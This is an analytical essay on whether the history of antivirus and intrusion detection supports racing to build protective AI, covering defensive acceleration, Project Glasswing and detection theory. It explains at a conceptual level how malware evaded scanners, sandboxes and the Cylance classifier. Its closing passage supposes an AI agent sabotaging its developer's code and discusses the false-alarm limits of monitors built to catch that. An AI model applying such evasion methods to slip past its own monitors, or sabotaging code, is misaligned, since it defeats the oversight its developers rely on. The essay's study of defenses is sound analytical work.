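# Does the history of malware defense support racing to build protective AI first?

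## The argument for building protective AI before attackers have it

Protective AI is artificial intelligence built or deployed to prevent harm by attackers or by other AI systems. Examples include programs that search software for security holes so that its owners can close them, and programs that watch a power grid for signs of intrusion. Some AI developers and policy writers argue that careful organizations must build such systems before attackers have equally powerful ones. The most ambitious version of this argument is that careful developers should race to stay at the front of AI research as a whole, because only those at the front can supply the protection in time.

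That is a forecast, and people who argue about it look for a precedent. They usually choose malware, which is software designed to harm or misuse the computers it runs on. Malware includes viruses, worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The comparison is attractive because attackers and defenders have been changing their methods in response to each other for about forty years, and security firms, governments and researchers have recorded much of what happened. Attackers repeatedly studied new defenses, which sometimes held and sometimes failed.

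### The basic terms

In 1998 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, added a feature that helps two computers keep track of which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The new code checked where a range of received data ended but not where it began, so a sender could crash the machine remotely by supplying a starting point that made the arithmetic go wrong. A mistake that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids is called a vulnerability, or flaw. A working method or program that uses the flaw, such as instructions for constructing the message that crashes the machine, is an exploit. A program that used this exploit to spread from computer to computer and crash each one would be malware.

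*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenBSD that went unnoticed for 27 years, until the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search for vulnerabilities. OpenBSD's maintainers then issued a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, but a patch protects a machine only once someone installs it.

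If attackers had already been using the flaw when it became public, it would have been a zero-day, so called because defenders have had no days to prepare. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about. A report of thousands of zero-days in this broader sense does not mean that there were thousands of attacks.

### Three versions of the argument

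Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the general argument in 2022. He compared developing very powerful AI to racing through a minefield, where every developer wants to be ahead but one who steps on a mine endangers all the rest. He hoped that the cautious developers, taken together, would always be strong enough to contain the incautious ones. If the cautious developers abstained from AI, the incautious ones would probably end up with the stronger systems. So he proposed "defensive deployment", in which cautious developers hold a system back while it might cause a catastrophe, then deploy it urgently once they are confident that it is safe. One of his examples is computer security, where a hostile AI will have a harder time finding holes if many people are using AI of similar power to find and patch them.

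Karnofsky listed six measures, including defensive deployment and avoiding races. He also recognized that the argument for defensive deployment could mislead developers, since any developer will find it easy to believe that its own systems are safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore go ahead.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, arrived at a similar idea in 2023 out of concern about the concentration of power, and called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His *d/acc* (2025) restates the idea as speeding up technologies that shift the balance from offense toward defense, and choosing ones that do not give more power to central authorities. These include air filters and quickly made vaccines as well as secure software. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone, he applied the idea to hacking.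 If only attackers had a superhuman bug finder, they would find plenty of bugs. Once everyone has one, Buterin expects developers to run it on their own code before releasing it, so that attackers come too late. He concedes that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among cybersecurity experts, and he expects bugs to survive where the hard part is working out what people want the software to do.

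Anthropic acted on a version of this argument in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it "will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The company wanted defenders to have "a durable advantage". In the later *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it hopes for "a permanent advantage" instead.

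### Building defenses, building them early, and racing

These authors do not all recommend the same thing. The claim that people should build defenses differs from the claim that they should build them before attackers can attack, and both differ from the claim that careful developers should race in general AI capability to do so.

Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues for the mildest of these. Nouri wants the US government to fund models that learn what normal activity looks like on a power grid or in a DNA-synthesis laboratory, and that flag or stop whatever departs from it. The proposal doesn't require the world's strongest general-purpose model, and Nouri complains that too much of the industry's money already goes into such models.

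Buterin wants defenses built early but opposes a race for AI dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits on its computing. Buterin calls this risky and would rather limit everyone equally. If liability law proved too weak, he would support a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He also thinks defense becomes unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead of the others.

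Anthropic connects defense with the AI race in its Glasswing announcement, which describes the new hacking capabilities as another reason the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

Whether early defense requires a race depends partly on where protective ability comes from. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody trained Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit flaws, and that the skill was a by-product of general improvement in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is the normal pattern, getting the best bug finder first requires getting something close to the best general model first, so building early means racing. If specialized systems like Nouri's can provide the protection, defenders can build early without joining that race.

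### The five premises

Written out as steps, the argument for racing looks like this:

1. Attackers will get powerful AI whatever careful developers do.
2. Defenders who have it earlier can put protection in place in time.
3. That protection still holds once attackers have equal tools.
4. Building the AI helps defenders more than it arms attackers.
5. Racing is necessary to get the lead, and it costs less safety than the lead buys.

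The case for racing depends on all five premises, but someone who rejects premise 5 can still want defenses early. Even if each premise is plausible, it is less likely that all five are true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent.

The evidence initially supports Premise 1. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own analyses as evidence that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Nouri adds that there is no practical way to police open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The head start, or the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one, also looks short in the one case where people have tried to use it. According to Schneier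 on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), by May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and GPT-5.5 was already on general release.

However, it was another leading developer that closed that gap, by releasing a product. The episode is therefore good evidence that a lead is short while the leading companies keep releasing strong models, but much weaker evidence about what attackers would have if all of those companies held back. Buterin's rule of thumb is that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. On that estimate, attackers would eventually catch up, but five years would be a very long head start in this field.

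Premise 2 concerns a different kind of speed. When Carlini and colleagues published, over 99 percent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, partly because people had to check the reports before sending them on. Many of the organizations that need the patches are also slow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", companies that rely heavily on old software, staff their security poorly and struggle to follow good practice. A bug finder used by Microsoft protects such a company only to the extent that Microsoft's patches reach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that people use their warning time at all. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

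Advocates of protective AI disagree about premise 3. Anthropic hopes defenders can gain a permanent advantage, and Buterin hopes for an equilibrium that favors them. Nouri expects the race between attackers and defenders to continue forever, and compares attackers to pathogens that evolve to evade vaccines. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offer a way to think about this disagreement in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, which models what happens when both sides invest more. They find that for attacks through software flaws, growing investment favors offense at first and defense once investment is high enough.

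To illustrate this with a toy calculation, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender have the same tool, which finds each flaw with probability p, independently for each side. The attacker can use only flaws the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × p × (1 − p). A weak tool (p = 0.1) leaves the attacker 9, a middling one (p = 0.5) leaves 25, and an excellent one (p = 0.99) leaves about 1, which is Buterin's endgame. If defenders fix only a fraction q of the flaws they find, the number becomes 100 × p × (1 − qp). When q is one half, this number keeps rising as the tool improves, from 9.5 with the weak tool to about 50 with the excellent one. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on premise 2, because in this sketch improving both sides' tools always helps the attacker unless defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find.

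Premise 4 is in doubt because most of the tools are as useful for attack as for defense. Carlini and colleagues say the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software vast numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers came into large-scale use, some people feared they would help attackers find more flaws. They did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defense. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course in the long run, but concede that attackers could come out ahead in the short run if the leading laboratories release models carelessly. This is a single favorable precedent, chosen by the company that built the model. An earlier Anthropic draft, leaked and quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity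 experts rattled*, was more pessimistic and warned of coming models whose exploits would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the net effect as open, saying that it will vary from tool to tool and that decisions about research and deployment can shift it.

Premise 5 compares two quantities that nobody has measured: the value of a lead and the safety that developers give up to get it. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained why a small lead might be worth a great deal. If every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If improvement is faster than exponential, the ratio between the leader and the others grows, and if it comes in one great leap, whoever gets there first may take everything. He meant this as a warning, but someone could also use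 it to argue for racing. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario Buterin was answering, expects that the extra work of making advanced AI reliably safe will delay a company by more than three months. A company with a shorter lead than that would lose it by doing the work.

Anyone who uses the history of malware to settle these premises also assumes that malware is a fair guide to AI. The attackers in that history were people with limited time, many of them after money, and the defenders who lost usually got another chance.

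### Telling a lasting gain from an arms race

A defense that works well at release may not work as well five years later. It gives a durable advantage if it still protects after attackers have seen it, had time to adapt and gained equal tools. It leads to escalation if attackers find a way around it, defenders respond, and both sides spend more with no lasting fall in harm. It leads to displacement if attackers switch to another method or victim. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts one such shift, in which attackers concentrate on old software whose flaws defenders can find but cannot reliably patch.

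Three measures, taken over several years, can tell these outcomes apart.

| | Harm | Attackers' costs | Share of machines compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable advantage | Falls and stays down after attackers adapt | Rise | Falls and stays down |
| Escalation | Dips at most, then recovers | Rise, along with defenders' costs | Dips at most, then recovers |
| Displacement | Falls on the closed route, rises elsewhere | Rise on the closed route | Falls in one group, rises in another |

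Displacement is the easiest to miss, because a study of only the protected machines will show a success. The harm column is also the hardest to fill in. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, but says the cost is hard to estimate.

Security companies more often publish counts of malware samples or blocked attacks, but neither shows whether customers are safer. One virus that rewrites its own code each time it spreads can produce thousands of distinct files, so the number of samples may soar because antivirus programs have become better at recognizing old ones. The number of blocked attacks can also rise while customers become less safe. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts, and attackers use automation to make 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the filter's maker can report 990 blocked attacks instead of 99, but its customers suffer ten break-ins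 instead of one.

### Tabarrok's claim that the balance rarely changes

Scholars have argued for decades over whether computer networks favor offense or defense, and they appear to lean toward offense, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) thinks both camps expect too much change. Attackers have not overrun the internet, defenders have not eliminated them, and no major country has gained a decisive edge, even though the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s and encryption, the internet and the smartphone have arrived. Tabarrok suggests that someone who had foreseen these developments would have predicted an upheaval in computer security. Tabarrok's tentative explanation for the stability is that every attacker is also a defender, since hackers have to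 protect their own machines, so a tool that favors attack or defense does not much favor one party.

If this is right, it weakens the argument for racing, because attackers' new tools are less dangerous than premise 1 implies and the defenders' head start is less likely to produce the lasting change described in premise 3.

The evidence for it is thin, however. Tabarrok's only numerical series on the cyber contest itself is the US military's cybersecurity budget, which grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold in total. This was roughly in step with the part of the economy that moved online. But a budget shows only what one side spent, not how much harm anyone suffered, and rising spending without a lasting fall in harm would be escalation, which is a poor sort of stability. It is also unclear whether such a budget tracks defense. According to an article from the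 Council on Foreign Relations, the National Security Agency's total spending on cyber missions is classified, and publicly known federal spending suggests a tilt toward offense.

Readers of Tabarrok's post raised a deeper problem. People put their savings and businesses online because encryption had made it reasonably safe, and if defense had failed, there would be much less online to steal. A steady rate of loss on a much larger sum may therefore hide a large success for defenders. Internet-wide totals can't show whether it does, so it is necessary to examine what attackers did after particular defenses appeared.

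## Antivirus software and the virus writers who adapted to it

Antivirus software tries to recognize malicious programs on a computer. It is a demanding test of premise 3, that protection still holds once attackers have equal tools, because virus writers could always buy the software and try their viruses against it before releasing them. The theory of virus detection was also discouraging almost from the start.

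### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can separate viruses from all other programs without error. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, which means altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. The proof is short:

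1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. An attacker writes a program called CV, for "contradictory virus", which contains a copy of D and begins by running D on CV itself.
3. If D answers that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing. CV is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers that CV is not a virus, CV infects another program. CV is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.
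5. Whatever D answers about CV is false, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans reaches the same result from Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether that program will ever finish running. Evans takes any program P, redirects its changes to throwaway copies of files in case P is already a virus, and attaches infecting code to the end. The combined program infects something only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether P finishes, which Turing had shown no program can do for every P.

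Watching what programs do, instead of reading their code, does not solve the problem. Cohen's example was a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into something a computer can run. A compiler can produce a new version of itself, so it fits the definition of a virus while doing legitimate work. Cohen's argument shows that every detector gets at least one program wrong. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs that argument with a proof of a stronger result, that some viruses are undetectable, meaning no error-free detector can identify them.

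These proofs apply to any detector that is itself a program, so they would apply to an AI far more capable than any human analyst. They show that every detector makes some mistake, but not that the mistakes are common or involve viruses anyone has written. As Evans points out, a detector can avoid missing viruses by flagging every program, or avoid false alarms by flagging none, and antivirus makers choose a compromise. According to Balzarotti, in *A short history of Malware Research*, a detector for viruses of limited length can work quickly if it is allowed rare false alarms. A computer's owner can also run a suspect program in a way that keeps it from changing anything important, without having to determine whether it is a virus.

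Cohen concluded that a defender can design a scheme to detect any particular virus, but an attacker can write a virus that evades any given scheme. For example, if a virus marks infected files with the number 1234567, a defender can refuse to run files that carry the mark, but this works only until the attacker changes the number. Cohen expected viruses and defenses to coexist and evolve, with no clear winner.

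Leonard Adleman, Cohen's adviser, was more pessimistic and concluded in 1989 that protection based on detecting viruses was unlikely to succeed. By then, John McAfee and others were selling such protection. According to Balzarotti, Cohen argued in 1991 that scanning for known viruses was impractical, and the researchers Kumar and Spafford replied a year later that scanners were worth more than Cohen had calculated, because they were flexible and barely disrupted people's work.

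### Signatures, encrypted viruses and mutation engines

The first viruses that infected files spread exact copies of themselves, which made them easy to find. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how an analyst would pick out a signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of a virus and was unique to it. The antivirus program searched each file for every signature on its list and reported any match.

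Signature scanning gave permanent protection against a virus that never changed. The main difficulty was speed, since the list of signatures kept growing and computers were slow. Analysts noticed that almost all viruses were under 4 kilobytes long and that most sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Carey Nachenberg, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, recalls that signature scanning worked well "for quite a while".

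Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus scrambles its main code with a different key each time it spreads, so no fixed sequence from that code appears in every copy. Encryption was easy to add because it needed only a short extra routine to unscramble the code. But that routine stayed the same from copy to copy, so analysts could usually take a signature from it. These signatures were short, often from routines with only 10 to 15 distinct bytes, so they caused more false alarms. Antivirus makers therefore added a second check that tried to undo the simpler kinds of encryption and examine the code underneath. By 1997 Nachenberg considered encrypted viruses a minor problem.

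The virus writers' next response, the polymorphic virus, took them much more work. It carries a "mutation engine" that writes a new unscrambling routine for every infection, so scanners have no constant sequence to search for. The most complex engines could generate billions of billions of billions of different routines. An elaborate engine often took weeks or months to write, but for a time it placed a heavy burden on defenders too. An analyst had to study each difficult virus and write a special program to recognize it, which could take days or months. These programs slowed down the whole scanner and often produced false alarms.

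From about 1995, several antivirus companies regained the advantage with a technique called generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspect program in a simulated computer, where it can do no damage. If the program is a polymorphic virus, it must unscramble its own main code to work. The scanner checks the simulated memory at intervals and can identify the unscrambled code with an ordinary signature, because the mutation engine changes how the main code is scrambled but not the code itself. An analyst could now add a new polymorphic virus to the list in minutes or hours. If an engine took its author 160 hours to write and an analyst four hours to defeat, the attacker spent 40 hours for every hour the defender spent.

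This was probably the antivirus industry's best moment, but the advantage had an obvious weak point, because the scanner has to stop the simulation at some point. Nachenberg estimated that running every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but ordinary users would not wait that long. Stopping too early would let through a virus that wasted time before unscrambling itself. He compared the choice of when to stop to Turing's problem of telling whether a program will ever finish. He claimed only that "the current polymorphic virus battle is under control", and he conceded that entire classes of polymorphic virus escaped the technique and might be no harder to write than the ones it caught.

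Virus writers found ways to evade detection in simulated test environments. *Defenses Against Malware*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, describes malware that checks for signs of such an environment and does nothing harmful if it finds them, and malware that waits for hours or days so that the test might end first. When defenders made their test environments more realistic, malware authors looked for subtler signs.

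### Heuristics and the criminals who sold disguises

A signature, even one applied inside a simulated computer, requires a specimen of the virus, so somebody usually has to be attacked first. Antivirus makers tried to avoid this with heuristics, rules that score a program for suspicious features such as scrambled code or an unusual combination of requests to the operating system. If the score passes a threshold, the antivirus program flags the file, even if nobody has seen it before. A low threshold catches more new malware but also flags more legitimate software, including some programs whose makers scramble the code to prevent copying.

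Cohen had foreseen the weakness in 1984, when he wrote that an attacker who knows the threshold can make a virus that stays within it. Criminals later sold this kind of evasion as a service. The journalist Brian Krebs, in Krebs on Security (2014), describes "crypting" services that disguised a customer's malware, tested it against all the antivirus products on the market and repeated the process until none of them detected it. Some services automated the process and messaged the customer when the file was ready. The method closely resembles step 2 of Cohen's proof, in which the virus runs the detector and then acts on the result.

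For a while, heuristics seemed to have brought the daily flood of malware under control. Once crypting was widespread, someone who opened a malicious attachment within 12 to 24 hours of criminals sending it out would very likely get no warning from antivirus software. Criminals also no longer needed the skill to write a mutation engine, because a specialist could spread the cost of that skill over many customers.

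Still, if antivirus makers typically caught up in about a day, an attacker had to keep paying for new disguises, whereas a virus writer in the 1980s could release one program and leave it to spread. The disguises also hid only the file. One reader of the Krebs on Security article observed that criminals often changed the malicious file but kept it on the same website, and that the malware kept reporting to the same addresses. Defenders could therefore recognize an attack by monitoring networks.

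### Machine learning and the Cylance bypass

Somebody has to think of each heuristic rule. With machine learning, a defender instead collects many malicious and harmless programs and has a computer work out which features distinguish them. Researchers were doing this by 1995, using a small neural network to look for viruses in the part of a disk that starts the computer. Balzarotti, a professor of computer security, reports that a 2001 system by Schultz and colleagues achieved about 97 percent accuracy but wrongly flagged 3.8 to 6 percent of harmless programs. On a computer with 10,000 harmless programs, that would be 380 to 600 false alarms.

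Researchers often reported better results for later systems, but Balzarotti concludes that most of the experiments were wrong or biased. Some used wrong labels. Some also trained detectors on malware newer than the test samples, an advantage the detectors would never have in use. He also thinks researchers kept forgetting that attackers can evade every detection model.

Cylance's antivirus product, an early example of protective AI that met this problem, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reported that they could get most known malware past it by adding text taken from a harmless program. According to SecurityWeek, the product appeared to give special treatment to files associated with that program. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*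 (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85 percent of the malicious files tested. Cylance measured 50 percent in its own tests. The center judged that an attacker would need little effort and no great skill, since they would not have to rewrite the malware.

Within three days, Cylance had changed the model, removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and sent the update automatically to customers whose machines were connected. That is much faster than most organizations install ordinary patches, which supports premise 2, at least for defenses that a company can update remotely. The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the reported method and make similar ones harder to find. But it did not expect an easy solution to the underlying weakness, which it considered common in machine learning. It thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate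 freedom for tampering" and advised makers of such products to keep using signatures and rules as well.

The researchers were testing the product, so their results do not show how many customers suffered attacks of this kind. The results are better evidence of what attackers need. In Premise 3, attackers obtain AI as good as the defender's, but Skylight Cyber only had to study the neural network Cylance was selling, not build a better one. A defense that thousands of customers can buy may therefore face serious evasion well before attackers have equal tools.

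### Was antivirus dead?

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, told *The Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead". PBS reported his estimate that antivirus software let through about 55 percent of attacks. Dye softened the claim about a week later, telling Hackett (2014) in *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* that antivirus alone was not enough. Symantec had a commercial reason to say so, because antivirus still brought in more than 40 percent of its revenue but that revenue was falling, and the company was introducing services that looked for intruders who had already got in.

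If antivirus stops 45 percent of attacks and everything else is equal, computers without it should suffer about 1.8 times as many infections as computers with it (1 ÷ 0.55). Field studies can test this, and they have an advantage over laboratory tests, where testers choose the malware and there is no user at the computer.

*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) followed 50 people recruited on a Montreal university campus. Each bought a discounted laptop with Trend Micro antivirus already installed and used it normally for four months between October 2011 and April 2012. They brought the laptops in every month so the researchers could look for infections the antivirus had missed.

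The antivirus detected 95 threats on 19 of the 50 laptops (38 percent). The researchers found 18 more that it had missed, on 10 laptops. Sixteen of these were adware or other unwanted software, one was definitely malware, and one probably was. The antivirus caught 84 percent of the 113 known threats, and most of those it missed were relatively minor. The true share may be lower, because the antivirus and the researchers may both have missed some threats.

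The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many laptops would have become infected without antivirus. The researchers suggest almost one in two, but that assumes every detected threat would have caused an infection. They also found some evidence that people with more computer expertise were more likely to encounter threats. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018), a later article on the clinical-trial approach, reported that expertise, heavy network use and file sharing were each associated with more attacks. People who run antivirus may therefore differ from people who don't in ways that affect how often they encounter malware, which complicates any comparison between the two groups.

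Microsoft could compare computers with and without up-to-date antivirus on a large scale because its free removal tool runs every month on Windows computers. The tool removes certain common kinds of malware and, where the owner has agreed, reports whether antivirus is running. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 14* (Alyias, Batchelder and colleagues, 2013) found that about 24 percent of the computers scanned in late 2012 had no antivirus running or an out-of-date version. These computers were, on average, 5.5 times as likely to report an infection as those with up-to-date protection. Microsoft, which had just begun to include antivirus in Windows 8, publicized the result in *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013).

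*Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems* (Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues, 2015) used the same tool to follow more than 32 million computers in 126 countries from June to September 2014 and found a much larger gap. The security company SurfRight had found a much smaller one in late 2009 among more than 100,000 people who used its scanner.

| Data | Infected, with up-to-date antivirus | Infected, without it | Ratio |
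|---|---|---|---|
| SurfRight, 55 days in 2009 | 32% | 46% | 1.4 |
| Alyias and colleagues, monthly, late 2012 | 0.14–0.38% | 1.16–1.36% | 5.5 |
| Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, four months in 2014 | 1.33% | 21.43% | 16 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from who used each tool and what it looked for. People often run an extra scanner such as SurfRight's because they already suspect an infection, so its sample contained unusually many computers on which antivirus had failed. Microsoft's tool has the opposite bias because it looks only for selected common malware, which antivirus makers are also likely to know about. Some malware also switches antivirus off, so infection was the reason some computers in Microsoft's data were unprotected.

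Dye's estimate and Microsoft's figures can therefore both be roughly right. Antivirus stopped most of the common malware that its makers already knew, but much less of the malware that criminals had just disguised. The old malware was also still circulating. According to Microsoft, nearly 17 percent of computers running its antivirus products encountered malware in the first half of 2013, and the products blocked it.

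This supports the best reply to "antivirus is dead", which is that antivirus curbed cheap mass infection by old malware and made attackers spend time and money on new versions. Old malware could still infect the roughly one in four computers that lacked up-to-date protection, but attackers had to keep changing it to infect the rest reliably. The evidence that this took more time and money is the months spent on mutation engines and the market in crypting. None of these studies measured attackers' total spending, and the infection figures stop in 2014, so they are weak evidence about antivirus today.

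Attackers might simply have moved to unprotected computers. The 2014 data give some reason to doubt this, because unprotected computers had fewer infections in countries where a larger share of computers was protected (a correlation of −0.85). Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues suggest that antivirus may work a little like vaccination, by leaving malware fewer machines to spread from. They also suggest that people in those countries may be more careful, and their study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

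The gains were not stable, however. BetaNews' *Windows 7 shows higher infection rates than XP* (2014) reports that the infection rate Microsoft measured rose from 5.6 to 17.8 per 1,000 computers in the last quarter of 2013. The largest cause was a program advertised as protection against unwanted browser add-ons.

### What it was worth to be ahead

Antivirus makers were ahead of polymorphic virus writers for at least a couple of years in the mid-1990s, when an analyst could undo months of an attacker's work in an afternoon. They seem to have been ahead again when heuristics were new. Neither lead depended on one company reaching the technique long before everyone else. Several companies adopted generic decryption within about two years, and their customers' protection depended on how quickly each company could respond to the next virus.

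That kind of lead lasts only while somebody maintains it. In the first half of 2014, Microsoft found that computers with expired antivirus were four times as likely to be infected as computers with current antivirus, and almost as likely as computers with none. People who let their antivirus expire may be careless in other ways too, so the expired software may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a product that loses most of its value when the updates stop seems unlikely to provide a permanent advantage. Antivirus gave durable protection against particular old viruses, but with new ones, defenders and virus writers mostly kept escalating against each other.

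For many infections, an antivirus update that came a day late was good enough, because it could still remove the malware and the victim had lost little. Ransomware made the delay more harmful, because an update the next day could remove a program such as CryptoLocker but could not unlock the victim's files. One reader of the Krebs on Security article wrote that it explained how CryptoLocker had infected PCs at the reader's workplace.

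## Intrusion detection and the problem of false alarms

Antivirus software mostly examines files, so it has little to examine when an intruder logs in with a stolen password. An intrusion detection system monitors how people and programs use a computer or network and raises an alarm at signs of misuse, such as a clerk's account copying the whole payroll database at three in the morning.

An intrusion detection system can be useful even if it keeps nobody out. Once inside, an intruder usually has to look around, reach more machines and find something worth stealing or locking, so defenders who notice early enough can still prevent most of the harm. Premise 2, that defenders can put protection in place in time, therefore depends here on whether somebody acts on the alarm before the intruder finishes. Premise 3, that the protection lasts, depends on whether intruders who expect to be watched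 can pass for ordinary users.

### Known attacks and unusual behavior

Dorothy Denning, then a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gave the field its best-known early design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that someone exploiting a system's weaknesses will use it abnormally, and that the computer's own activity records will show this. The design works as follows:

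1. The computer writes a record whenever a user or program does something, such as opening a file or failing to log in.
2. The detector builds a profile of what is normal for each user or program, for example how many wrong passwords a person types in an hour.
3. It compares new records with the profile and marks large departures as anomalies.
4. A set of rules determines what happens next, such as updating the profile or warning a security officer.

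It is hard to decide how large a departure from normal should trigger an alarm. One of Denning's tests flags any value more than d standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the average. Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most 1/d² of normal values lie that far out. With d = 4, up to 1 normal value in 16 could cause a false alarm, though only about 1 in 16,000 would if the values followed a bell curve. People's use of computers often doesn't follow a bell curve, so the theory alone gives little idea of how many false alarms to expect.

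Denning's approach is called anomaly detection. The alternative, called misuse detection or signature detection, is to describe known attacks in advance and look for matches. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes the strengths and limits of each. Those of signatures are the same here as in antivirus software. Anomaly detection can catch an attack nobody has seen before, or an employee abusing legitimate access, but an intruder may gradually train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

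Anomaly detection looks more likely to give defenders a lasting advantage, because they do not need to have seen an attack before to detect it. Nouri proposes this approach for power grids.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it is 99 percent accurate for both the sick and the healthy. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having the disease, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. Most people overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to intrusion detection.

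He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. Its computers write 1,000,000 activity records a day. Two attempted intrusions occur each day and each leaves about 10 records, so about 20 of the million records come from intrusions.

Let I mean that a record comes from an intrusion, and A that the detector raises an alarm about it. The officer needs to know P(I|A), the probability that a record comes from an intrusion, given that there was an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

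P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

P(I) is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002, and P(not I) is 0.99998. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion record, so that P(A|I) = 1, and wrongly flags only 1 harmless record in 100,000, so that P(A|not I) = 0.00001. Then:

P(I|A) = 0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

The detector raises 20 real alarms a day and about 10 false ones, so about 67 percent of its alarms are real. The table shows the results at other false alarm rates, still assuming that the detector misses nothing.

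| Harmless records wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

A detector that wrongly flags 1 record in 1,000 could truthfully be advertised as 99.9 percent accurate, even though 98 percent of its alarms would be false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate still, classifying 99.998 percent of records correctly.

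Catching more intrusions hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. If the detector with the 1-in-100,000 false alarm rate catches only 70 percent of intrusion records instead of all of them, that share falls from 67 to 58 percent. For most alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be lower than roughly the share of all records that come from intrusions and that the detector catches. Axelsson did not expect this to get easier, because faster computers would write more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

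The same arithmetic applies to an AI that watches for other rare and dangerous acts, such as a customer asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, or an AI agent sabotaging its developer's code. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, and 10 are dangerous. A monitor that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1 request in 100,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. At Axelsson's site, about two-thirds of the alarms from a monitor with the same error rates were real. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but dangerous requests would be just as rare.

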